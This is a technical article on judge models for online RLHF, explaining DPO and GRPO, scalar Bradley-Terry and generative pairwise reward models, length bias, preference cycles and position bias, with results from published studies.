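# Choosing the judge for online RLHF: scalar, generative pairwise and multi-objective reward models

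## How a judge labels data in an online RLHF loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A developer starts with a model that has already learned from example answers to follow instructions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), collects verdicts on which of two answers to the same question is better, and adjusts the model so that it writes more answers like the better ones. In offline RLHF the developer collects all the verdicts before training starts, while in online RLHF the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, and these need new verdicts. A second model, called the judge, usually supplies them.

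The prompt, x, is the text the model receives. The policy, π, is the model being trained. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y and writes by sampling from those probabilities. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, plus a label for which is better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". A reward, r(x, y), is a number for how good a response is. Most of the theory assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward and the probability that one response beats another is the sigmoid (an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1) of its reward minus the other's.

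Judges come in three main types. A scalar reward model reads one prompt and one response and outputs one number. A generative pairwise judge is a language model that reads two responses to the same prompt and writes which is better. Some versions write out their reasoning first. A multi-objective reward model has several output heads, each scoring one quality such as helpfulness or safety. A small network called the gate reads the prompt and sets the weight of each head. Any of the three can label data in the loop, but what the judge has to get right depends on how the training algorithm uses its output.

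### The objective and the DPO loss

If training maximized the judge's reward and nothing else, the policy would drift toward whatever text scores highest, including text that scores well by accident. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

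Here d is the distribution of prompts and π₀ is the reference policy, normally the SFT model. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses generated by the current policy π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since an unpenalized policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

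The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose π₀ gives two responses equal probability and the judge scores one of them a single point higher. At β = 1, the optimal policy favors that response by about 2.7 to 1. At β = 0.1, a setting used in practice, it favors it by about 22,000 to 1, even if the judge was wrong to give the extra point.

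Nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets around this. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy and a set of labeled pairs:

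$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

In this formula, π_θ is the policy with trainable parameters θ, y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the sigmoid. Minimizing the loss increases the ratio of y_w's probability to y_l's under the policy, relative to the same ratio under the reference model.

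Each β-scaled log ratio acts as an implicit reward, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient weights each pair by the sigmoid of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. When the policy and reference are identical, every pair has weight one half. The weight falls toward zero as the implicit rewards favor the chosen response more strongly, and rises toward one as they favor the rejected response. This is sensible if the labels are right, but if the judge mislabels a pair that the policy had in the correct order, the bad label gets extra weight.

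### One round of the loop

DPO began as an offline method, with a fixed set of pairs. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published an open recipe for running it online, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the policy and a scalar reward model of the same size as the judge. One round goes like this:

1. Take the current policy. In the first round this is the SFT model.
2. Draw 20,000 prompts and sample n responses to each, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is, so two settings give more varied candidates.)
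3. Score every response with the judge and rank the responses to each prompt.
4. Keep the top and bottom response as a preference pair and discard everything in between. If the two are identical, drop the prompt.
5. Train the policy with DPO on the accumulated pairs, with the SFT model as π₀ and β = 0.1, and go back to step 1.

Dong and colleagues ran three rounds, using 60,000 prompts in total. Their formal algorithm computes each round's policy from all the pairs collected so far. In the actual runs, they continued from the previous round's checkpoint instead of restarting from the SFT model, which halved the training time with no performance loss that they could see. The reference stayed fixed, so the KL penalty always measured distance from the original SFT model.

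The paper is inconsistent about n, the number of responses sampled per prompt. The implementation section sets n = 8 and describes the pair as the best and worst of 8, but the paragraph on data generation gives 20,000 × 16 responses per round. A side experiment on response length has the same mismatch, with 8 responses per prompt in the text and 16 in the figure caption. Sampling 8 responses at each of the two temperatures would give 16, but the algorithm as printed assigns n/2 to each. Depending on which number is right, a round requires 160,000 or 320,000 judge scores.

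Dong and colleagues treat keeping only the best and worst responses in a batch as a form of exploration. Two random samples from one policy are often similar, so the policy learns little from comparing them. The best and worst differ more, and both are still text the policy can produce.

They chose a scalar judge for this step, although they had also trained a pairwise one that did better on reasoning in a static test. Ranking n responses with a scalar model takes n scores, and pairwise ranking is more complicated. They had also seen responses grow longer over the rounds, and a length penalty is easy to subtract from a scalar score.

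### Loops that use the size of the score

DPO uses only which response ranked higher, so top and bottom judge scores of 5 and 1 produce the same preference pair as scores of 500 and 1. Two other common algorithms use the scores themselves.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains the policy by reinforcement learning on the judge's score minus the KL term, r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It usually holds four networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the judge and a value network that predicts future reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples a group of N responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. In the form that Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used, the advantage of response i is

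$$A(y_i\mid x)=r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x,y_j)$$

GRPO makes responses that score above average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to the gap. Three responses with scores 5, 3 and 1 have advantages 2, 0 and −2. If the judge overrates the best one and gives it a 9, the advantages become about 4.7, −1.3 and −3.3, and the middle response loses probability even though its score hasn't changed. A DPO pair made from the best and worst responses would stay the same. GRPO therefore needs a judge whose score gaps reflect differences in quality, while DPO can use one that only puts the best and worst responses in the right order.

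### Why a model does the labeling

Each round of online RLHF needs new preference labels for tens of thousands of prompts before the next can begin, and Dong and colleagues say open-source groups cannot afford to pay people for them. They instead used a judge trained once on existing preference datasets, some with human labels and many with labels from GPT-4.

Dong and colleagues conjectured that a model that learns to tell good responses from bad ones generalizes better to unfamiliar text than a model that learns to produce good ones. This would explain why using a judge trained on a fixed set of comparisons can work better than training the policy directly on the same data, even though the judge cannot contain more information about preferences than the comparisons do.

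*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared offline and iterative DPO on small Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A gold evaluator, a reward model standing in for true human preference, labeled all the original data and graded all the results. Offline DPO trained on the labeled pairs. Iterative DPO first trained a separate judge on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, and then ran three rounds with that judge. Iterative DPO performed better at both sizes. The separate judge also matched the gold evaluator's preferences more closely than the DPO policy's implicit reward did, and it was more accurate on newly generated responses.

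Zhang and colleagues then tested training without fresh responses. They trained a judge and used its probabilities as soft labels on the old pairs, so a 70 percent preference counted as 0.7 instead of 1. The resulting policies performed about as well as those from iterative DPO and took roughly 42 percent less time to train. Much of the benefit credited to online data may therefore come from having a separate judge.

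### What fresh responses add

Dong and colleagues reported the best-known results for the online loop, using length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, a GPT-4 model compares each response to 805 prompts with one from GPT-4, and a statistical correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The win rate was 10.2 percent for the SFT model, 22.5 percent after offline DPO, and 31.3 percent after three online rounds. The online rounds added little on academic tests. Accuracy on grade-school math was 74.2 percent after SFT, 79.8 percent after offline DPO, and 80.7 percent after the online rounds. Most of the extra gain was in how the model converses, and its sample responses have more detail and formatting.

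Some of the increase from 22.5 to 31.3 could come from differences other than fresh data. The offline baseline trained for one epoch on another dataset, Nectar, which had different prompts and labels that did not come from Dong and colleagues' judge.

Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, ran a much tighter comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one scalar judge, Athene-RM-8B, and varied how many training updates passed before the latest policy took over the writing of responses. In their offline condition the starting model wrote everything. These are the length-controlled win rates, with two different GPT-4 models as evaluator:

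| Training | Updates between refreshes | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 55.0 |

With the judge held constant, refreshing the responses adds 20 to 30 points over offline DPO. Refreshing every ten updates works about as well as refreshing at every update, which helps when the judge is slow. Online DPO beats GRPO in the table, but on Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, GRPO scored higher, 54.3 to 50.4, with GPT-4o as the judge. The size of the gains may be overstated, because the judge used in training favored length and responses grew longer during the online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues addressed this only by picking checkpoints on a length-normalized score.

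Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theory of the gain based on coverage, which measures how well the responses in the training data represent the ones the ideal policy would write. Offline data keeps the coverage of the starting policy throughout training. Online, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch is more informative than the last. In a simplified model, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C·ln(1/ε) comparisons online and at least C/ε² offline in the worst case, where C depends on the initial coverage. For ε = 0.01, ln(1/ε) is about 5 and 1/ε² is 10,000. The proof assumes a perfect judge, whose labels follow the true preferences exactly.

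Coverage also limits the online loop. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves in an idealized setting that DPO leaves the probability of an excellent response unchanged if that response never appears in the comparisons. A judge can only rank what the policy has written, and the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) accordingly describes online preference optimization as reshaping a model's existing behavior more than extending it. Pan and colleagues also found that raising the quality of the chosen responses reliably improved the trained policy, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. If that holds for best-and-worst pairs, a judge's errors in picking the best response harm the policy more than its errors in picking the worst.

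Some experiments find no overall advantage for a policy's own responses. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) kept the algorithm and the judge fixed and changed only where the responses came from. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's own responses beat responses from a pool of other models by 5.7 points on math prompts and 7.0 on coding, but lost by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on recommendations. Overall, the two sources scored nearly the same, at 27.3 and 27.9, and an equal mix scored 29.4. The apparent conflict with the Meta result is mostly a matter of terminology. Li and Khashabi sampled their "on-policy" responses once, from the starting model, which Lanchantin and colleagues call offline. Their experiment tests whose responses to use and provides little evidence about refreshing them.

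The best source of responses to label also depends on the starting policy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, using either the policy's own responses or a fixed outside set in each round, and tested every combination. The same small judge, PairRM, labeled all the data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better on its own responses from the start (34.0 against 27.7 after one round). Zephyr-7B, a weaker model, did worse on its own responses at first (13.7 against 20.8), but after one round on the outside set, its own responses worked better (33.3 against 23.8). Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, never benefited more from its own responses. Sun and colleagues argue that a weak policy rarely writes anything good enough to learn from and needs varied outside examples first.

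They also propose a check that takes little compute and can be run before starting a loop. The judge compares the policy's responses with the outside ones, and training switches to on-policy data once the policy's own responses win more than half the time. Llama-3 began with a win rate of 62 percent, Zephyr with 40 and Phi-2 with 23, which correctly predicted which set helped each model more. The check failed once, for a Zephyr model that had already trained on its own responses and won 58 percent of the time, but still gained more from the outside set.

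## Scalar Bradley-Terry reward models

The scalar reward model is the standard judge in RLHF, and both Dong et al. and the Meta team used it. It takes little compute because it scores each response in a single forward pass and generates no text.

Developers build one from an ordinary language model. At each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a long vector called the hidden state, and its output layer converts that vector into a score for every possible next token. To make a reward model, the developer removes the output layer and attaches a linear head, which multiplies the hidden state by one vector of weights:

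$$r_\phi(x,y)=w^{\top}h_\phi(x,y)$$

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, after the model has read the prompt and the whole response. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, w has 4,096 entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, lists reward models from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and reports that larger ones generally handle unfamiliar text better. Dong and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained for one pass over the data. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling* that one pass is the usual practice because further passes tend to overfit.

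### The loss and what it determines

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a positive strength p, and response i beats response j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). If p = exp(r), this becomes the sigmoid of the score difference:

$$P(y_i\succ y_j\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{e^{r(x,y_i)}+e^{r(x,y_j)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores one response 2.0 and the other 1.0. The strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, so the first should win 7.39/10.11 of the time, or 73 percent. Training maximizes the probability of the labels people actually gave, which is the same as minimizing

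$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

The derivative of this loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the chosen response's score and 1 − σ(Δ) with respect to the rejected one's. Each training step therefore raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other, with a weight equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite label. If the label agrees with the scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the weight is 27 percent. If people preferred the response with the lower score, it is 73 percent. A correctly ordered pair with a gap of 5 has a weight under 1 percent and hardly affects training. A tie has a weight of 50 percent, and the weight keeps rising as the rejected response's score moves further above the chosen one's, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes the gradient as largest when the two scores are similar. Mislabeled pairs can therefore have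 a large influence, as in DPO, whose loss has the same form.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same 73 percent, the same loss and the same gradient as 2.0 and 1.0. The added constant can also differ between prompts, because every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. So if an answer to a coding question scores 5 and a poem scores 3, we can't tell from the scores which response is better.

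The missing zero point is harmless in most of the loop. DPO pairs and GRPO advantages compare responses to the same prompt, so a constant added to all of that prompt's rewards cancels. It also cancels in the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, through Z(x). The missing zero point matters if a developer applies one cutoff to all prompts, for example by discarding every prompt whose best response scores below zero. The loss doesn't ensure that a score of zero represents the same quality on different prompts.

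The scale, by contrast, affects the predictions. Doubling the gap between two scores from 1 to 2 raises the predicted preference from 73 to 88 percent. But a gap reflects how consistently people choose one response over the other, which can differ from how much better it is. If every rater prefers the version without a typo, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, however trivial the typo. This is a problem for GRPO, which treats a large gap as a large difference in quality.

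For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta accounted for preference strength by subtracting a margin inside the sigmoid that was larger when raters expressed a stronger preference. In Lambert's example, a response rated 5 against one rated 2 has a margin of 3, so the model has to score the better response 3 points higher for the sigmoid to reach even 0.5. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

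Raters can also rank several responses at once, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT project, where they ranked four to nine per prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and scattering them through the training data made the reward model overfit. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses, so that prompts with more responses did not get more weight.

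### Length bias and the length penalty

People often prefer longer responses, sometimes for good reason, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained scalar reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama on three preference datasets and found that score correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. They then replaced the reward model in PPO with a formula that rewarded responses only for being close to a target length. In an automated evaluation, the resulting policies beat the SFT model 56, 59 and 64 percent of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58, 58 and 63 percent for policies trained with the reward model.

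The evaluator may also have favored length, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The longest of eight SFT responses won only 48, 57 and 52 percent of the time, even though on two of the datasets these responses were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty rules out padding and repetition, so the policy has to become more descriptive to reach the target.

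On one dataset, balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses eliminated the correlation between length and reward but cut the judge's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above chance. Data augmentation worked better, reducing the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 while accuracy rose slightly to 62.5 percent.

Dong and colleagues found a much weaker length bias in their judge in 2024. They sampled several SFT responses to each of 2,000 prompts and computed the correlation between score and length for each prompt. The mean correlation was 0.06 for their model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an earlier open reward model. They think the difference may come partly from their training data, which included three datasets whose preferred responses are shorter than the rejected ones. Even a bias this weak can add up over successive rounds, which may be why the policy's responses still grew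 much longer.

To counter this, Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 for each character before ranking the responses:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-0.001\,|y|$$

An extra 1,000 characters costs one point, so the longer response has to be good enough to win 73 percent of the time under the original scores just to draw level. The policy trained this way did much better on one conversation benchmark and much worse on the other:

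| Judge's score | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average response length | Grade-school math | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Minus 0.001 per character | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 | 78.8 | 66.5 |

Dong and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard, which they ran without a length correction, needs one. That is plausible, but its difficult prompts may also call for longer answers, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations. The length penalty shortens responses, but its effect on quality depends on the evaluator.

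Singhal and colleagues had less success with a similar penalty in PPO. On two of their three datasets, the reward did not rise during training. On the third, responses became shorter, but the evaluator preferred them to standard PPO's only 44 percent of the time. In Dong and colleagues' loop, the penalty only affects which responses are labeled chosen and rejected, which may be why it was easier to use.

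### Preference cycles

The main theoretical objection to scalar judges is that human preferences may be cyclic, which scalar scores can't represent. Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 percent of the time. To fit any one of these pairs, a Bradley-Terry model needs a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But the three gaps, A minus B, B minus C and C minus A, always add up to zero, so they can't all be 0.85.

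The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. With equal scores, the model predicts 50 percent for every pair. A beats B more often than that, which pushes A's score up in proportion to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, but A also loses to C more often than that, which pushes its score down by the same amount. The pushes cancel for B and C too, so no score moves, and because the loss is convex, no other fit is better. The judge therefore predicts 50 percent for three pairs that each have a clear favorite. In an online loop, small errors in the scores would decide which of the three became the chosen response.

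How much this matters depends on what causes the cycles. Some come from noise in the labels. If three responses are equally good and one rater labels each pair at random, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples look cyclic. In Lambert's description, the Bradley-Terry model treats observed preferences as noisy reflections of underlying strengths, and in this case the correct scores are equal.

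Other cycles may come from mixing raters who disagree. For example, if one third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B, then every individual is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Equal scores are then a fair average, but they hide each group's clear favorite. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so no mixture of consistent raters can make all three stronger than 67 percent. The 70 percent example therefore requires some people to change their criteria between pairs, perhaps choosing A over B for accuracy and C over A for tone.

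In practice, a judge doesn't need the right probabilities if it gets the order right. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 95 percent of the time. Scores that match the first two figures imply only 69 percent for the third, but they still put A first and C last, which is all DPO needs. Dong and colleagues take a similar view, calling the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that may not capture the full complexity of human preferences. This argument fails when preferences form a genuine cycle, because a cycle has no correct order.

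### The General Preference Model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a vector. In the simplest version of their General Preference Model (GPM), each response gets two numbers, (a, b), and the preference score of response i over response j is

$$s(y_i\succ y_j\mid x)=a_i b_j-b_i a_j$$

The sigmoid of s is the probability that i wins. Swapping the responses flips the sign of s, so the two probabilities add up to one and the order of presentation has no effect. If b = 1 for every response, s is a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

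If all the vectors have length one, s is the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second, measured counterclockwise. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the angles from A to B, B to C and C to A are all 120 degrees, so each score is sin 120° = 0.87 and each probability is 70 percent. This reproduces the cycle that the scalar model could not represent.

The full version uses longer vectors, made of several such pairs of numbers, and a gate that weights each pair according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough dimensions this can represent any set of pairwise preferences. It still needs only one pass per response, and comparing two vectors then takes only trivial arithmetic. Eight responses need 8 passes, whereas a judge that reads two responses together would need 28 to compare every pair of responses once.

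The test of GPM on cycles used four sets constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. GPM predicted 100 percent of the preferences correctly on each set, while a Bradley-Terry model got 50 to 63 percent. A fixed ranking can get at most two of every three pairs in a cycle right, so the scalar model came fairly close to that limit on three of the sets. The test pairs used responses from the training data in new combinations. The experiment confirms that GPM can represent cycles, but it provides no evidence about how common cycles are, because these ones were constructed.

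GPM's advantage is smaller on ordinary preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained GPM and Bradley-Terry models on the same 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a static accuracy benchmark. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, GPM scored 82.3 percent and Bradley-Terry 74.9. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6. Both GPM scores are the best of four vector sizes, which slightly inflates them.

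Training a policy requires turning these comparisons back into one number per response. Zhang and colleagues average each response's preference score against a sample of the policy's own responses. If the policy writes A, B and C equally often, each one's win and loss cancel, and the averages are all zero, just as with a scalar judge. The difference appears when the policy is unbalanced. If it writes mostly B, then A has a positive average and training makes A more likely, a correction that equal scalar scores could not provide. (Judges that issue separate verdicts on pairs need other ways of resolving cycles, which come later.)

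They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds under each judge, with two algorithms: SPPO, an existing method that trains on estimated win rates, and their own variant, GPO, which uses preference scores. These are the AlpacaEval 2 results after the last round:

| Judge size and algorithm | Judge | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | Bradley-Terry | 40.0 | 42.1 | 2,136 |
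| | GPM | 36.1 | 45.6 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | Bradley-Terry | 42.2 | 44.2 | 2,151 |
| | GPM | 37.7 | 48.3 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | Bradley-Terry | 42.6 | 40.9 | 1,948 |
| | GPM | 39.5 | 41.6 | 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | Bradley-Terry | 40.4 | 38.6 | 1,969 |
| | GPM | 39.0 | 41.5 | 3,249 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the raw win rates, which are higher under GPM in all four comparisons. But the responses are also longer under GPM, and the length-controlled win rates are lower in all four. GPM's apparent gains in policy training therefore seem to come from longer responses, and the results give little reason to think that cycles were limiting the scalar judge.

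### Scalar judges since 2025

Recent work suggests that the training data limited older scalar judges more than the loss did. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the labels. They collected 40 million preference pairs and trained eight models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million left after curation.

The curation began with about a million pairs. People verified a small part, and language models labeled the rest, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt. After each round, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs the current reward model predicted incorrectly or with low confidence, and for each one retrieved up to eight similar pairs to label. The number retrieved depended on 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so the search concentrated on the pairs that receive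 the most weight in the gradient. A second stage automatically filtered tens of millions more pairs, using agreement between reward models and language-model judges.

The table compares two of the resulting models with older scalar judges. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench that requires picking the best of several responses. The hard part of RM-Bench contains pairs in which the worse response has the more appealing style.

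| Scalar judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (2024) | 71.8 | 49.3 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 76.5 | 54.0 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 68.3 | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.1 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

The jump from 49.3 to 86.5 on the hard pairs matters especially for the online loop because it shows that a scalar judge can largely resist misleading style. More data alone did not produce this gain, as adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the starting model. Filtering by language models without human examples added 0.1 points. Human labels added 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 when they also had labeling guidelines, search engines and AI assistants.

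*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives another indication of how much data matters. Its training method, temporally coherent reward modeling, beat its baselines on larger models. It scored 68.1 on RewardBench 2 with Llama-3.1-8B and 53.2 with Qwen3-8B. Skywork-Reward-V2 models of the same size, built on the same two families, scored 84.1 and 78.2 with the ordinary loss. The setups differ in other ways, but data is the most likely reason for gaps this large.

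Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pre-train a judge, POLAR, on text without preference labels. POLAR takes a prompt, a reference response and a candidate, and outputs one number. In pre-training, it learns to score a candidate higher when it comes from the same language model as the reference than when it comes from a different one. The loss is Bradley-Terry, but nobody has to label the pairs, because the developer knows which model wrote each response. A shorter second stage uses human rankings of three responses. The best serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst.

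Dou and colleagues trained four policies with PPO and measured them on 20 benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 47.4 before training, 49.2 with the 2024 Skywork 8B judge, and 56.3 with the 7-billion-parameter POLAR. Part of POLAR's advantage comes from giving the judge a reference response. In an ablation with another policy, InternLM3-8B, which started at 56.5, a conventional scalar judge trained on the same human rankings raised the average to 59.7. Giving the judge references raised it to 60.8, and adding POLAR's pre-training raised it to 63.2. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the references left it at 56.4, so training with the judge produced gains that imitating the references did not. The drawback is that a person or a stronger model has to supply a good response to every prompt in the loop.

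Scalar judges still have trouble with text unlike their training data. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar judge and a generative one from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 43,000 prompts. On held-out data from the same sources, the scalar judge's rankings were closer to the correct ones, with a rank correlation of 0.67 against 0.59 for the generative judge. On RM-Bench, which came from elsewhere, the scalar judge was less accurate, at 75.7 percent against 81.3 percent.

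Lee and colleagues then combined the two. Their LatentRM first writes an evaluation of the candidate responses, and a linear head reads the hidden states in that evaluation to produce the scores. Training rewards evaluations that make the head's scores match human rankings. LatentRM reached 82.8 percent on RM-Bench and 72.1 percent on PPE Correctness, a set of problems with verifiable answers. Each figure comes from a single training run. Skywork-Reward-V2's 4-billion-parameter model, which scores responses without writing an evaluation, reached 81.6 and 74.7 percent on the same benchmarks after training on 26 million pairs. Written reasoning and a very large curated dataset seem to bring a small judge to about the same accuracy, but the reasoning adds computation to every judgment in the loop, while the dataset is curated only once.

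Generative judges may be the better choice at larger model sizes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found scalar models ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but only marginally better at 70 billion, while generative judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

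## Generative judges that compare two responses

A generative pairwise judge keeps the output layer that a scalar reward model discards, and uses it to write a verdict comparing two responses. An answer-only judge writes only the verdict, while a thinking judge writes its reasoning first.

### From two responses to a probability

Besides their scalar judge, Dong and colleagues trained an answer-only judge from the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct model. It works in three steps:

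1. Put the prompt and both responses into a template that labels the responses A and B.
2. Fine-tune the model to continue the template with the letter of the preferred response. The loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct letter.
3. To judge a new pair, run the model once and read the probabilities of the next token being A or B, p_A and p_B. The estimated probability that the first response is better is

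$$\hat P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

The division is necessary because the model also gives some probability to other tokens. If p_A is 0.60 and p_B is 0.30, the estimate is 67 percent.

The fraction above equals σ(z_A − z_B), where z_A and z_B are the logits of the two letters, the raw scores from which a language model computes token probabilities. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, but both logits depend on both responses, whereas each score in a scalar reward model depends on only one. Unlike a scalar model, the judge can therefore represent a preference cycle, and it can choose a different response when the two swap places.

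Reading the responses together should help most when they are nearly the same. Suppose two algebra solutions agree for five lines and then one drops a minus sign. A scalar model has to detect the error from that solution alone, and its score also reflects everything else about the solution. A pairwise judge can find the line where the two differ and mainly evaluate that.

Dong and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After both judges were trained on the same data, the pairwise judge scored 94.7 percent on the reasoning category of RewardBench and the scalar judge scored 86.4 percent. Their scores in the other three categories were within two points. However, the two judges also had different learning rates and batch sizes, so reading both responses together may not explain the whole gap. Fine-tuning also mattered, since the original model scored only 73.5 percent on reasoning when prompted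 to judge without it.

### Position bias

A pairwise judge may favor a response because of where it appears. Suppose one response is better by 0.4 logits, and the judge adds a bonus of 1 to whichever response comes first. If the better response comes first, its advantage is 1.4 logits, and the judge gives it an 80 percent chance of being better. If the worse response comes first, its advantage is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 logits, and the judge now prefers it, with a probability of 65 percent.

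The usual remedy for position bias during training is to randomize the order of the two responses, as Dong and colleagues did. If the preferred response is A as often as B, always leaning toward A does not reduce the loss. But randomizing removes only the average lean, so the judge can still favor whichever response comes first on some pairs and whichever comes second on others.

A more reliable fix is to judge each pair in both orders. In the example, the logit differences in favor of the better response are 1.4 and −0.6. Their average is 0.4, so the bonus cancels and the judge favors the better response with 60 percent probability. A developer who has only verdicts can instead drop every pair whose verdict changes with the order. Both methods double the number of judgments, and neither corrects a judge that makes the same mistake in both orders.

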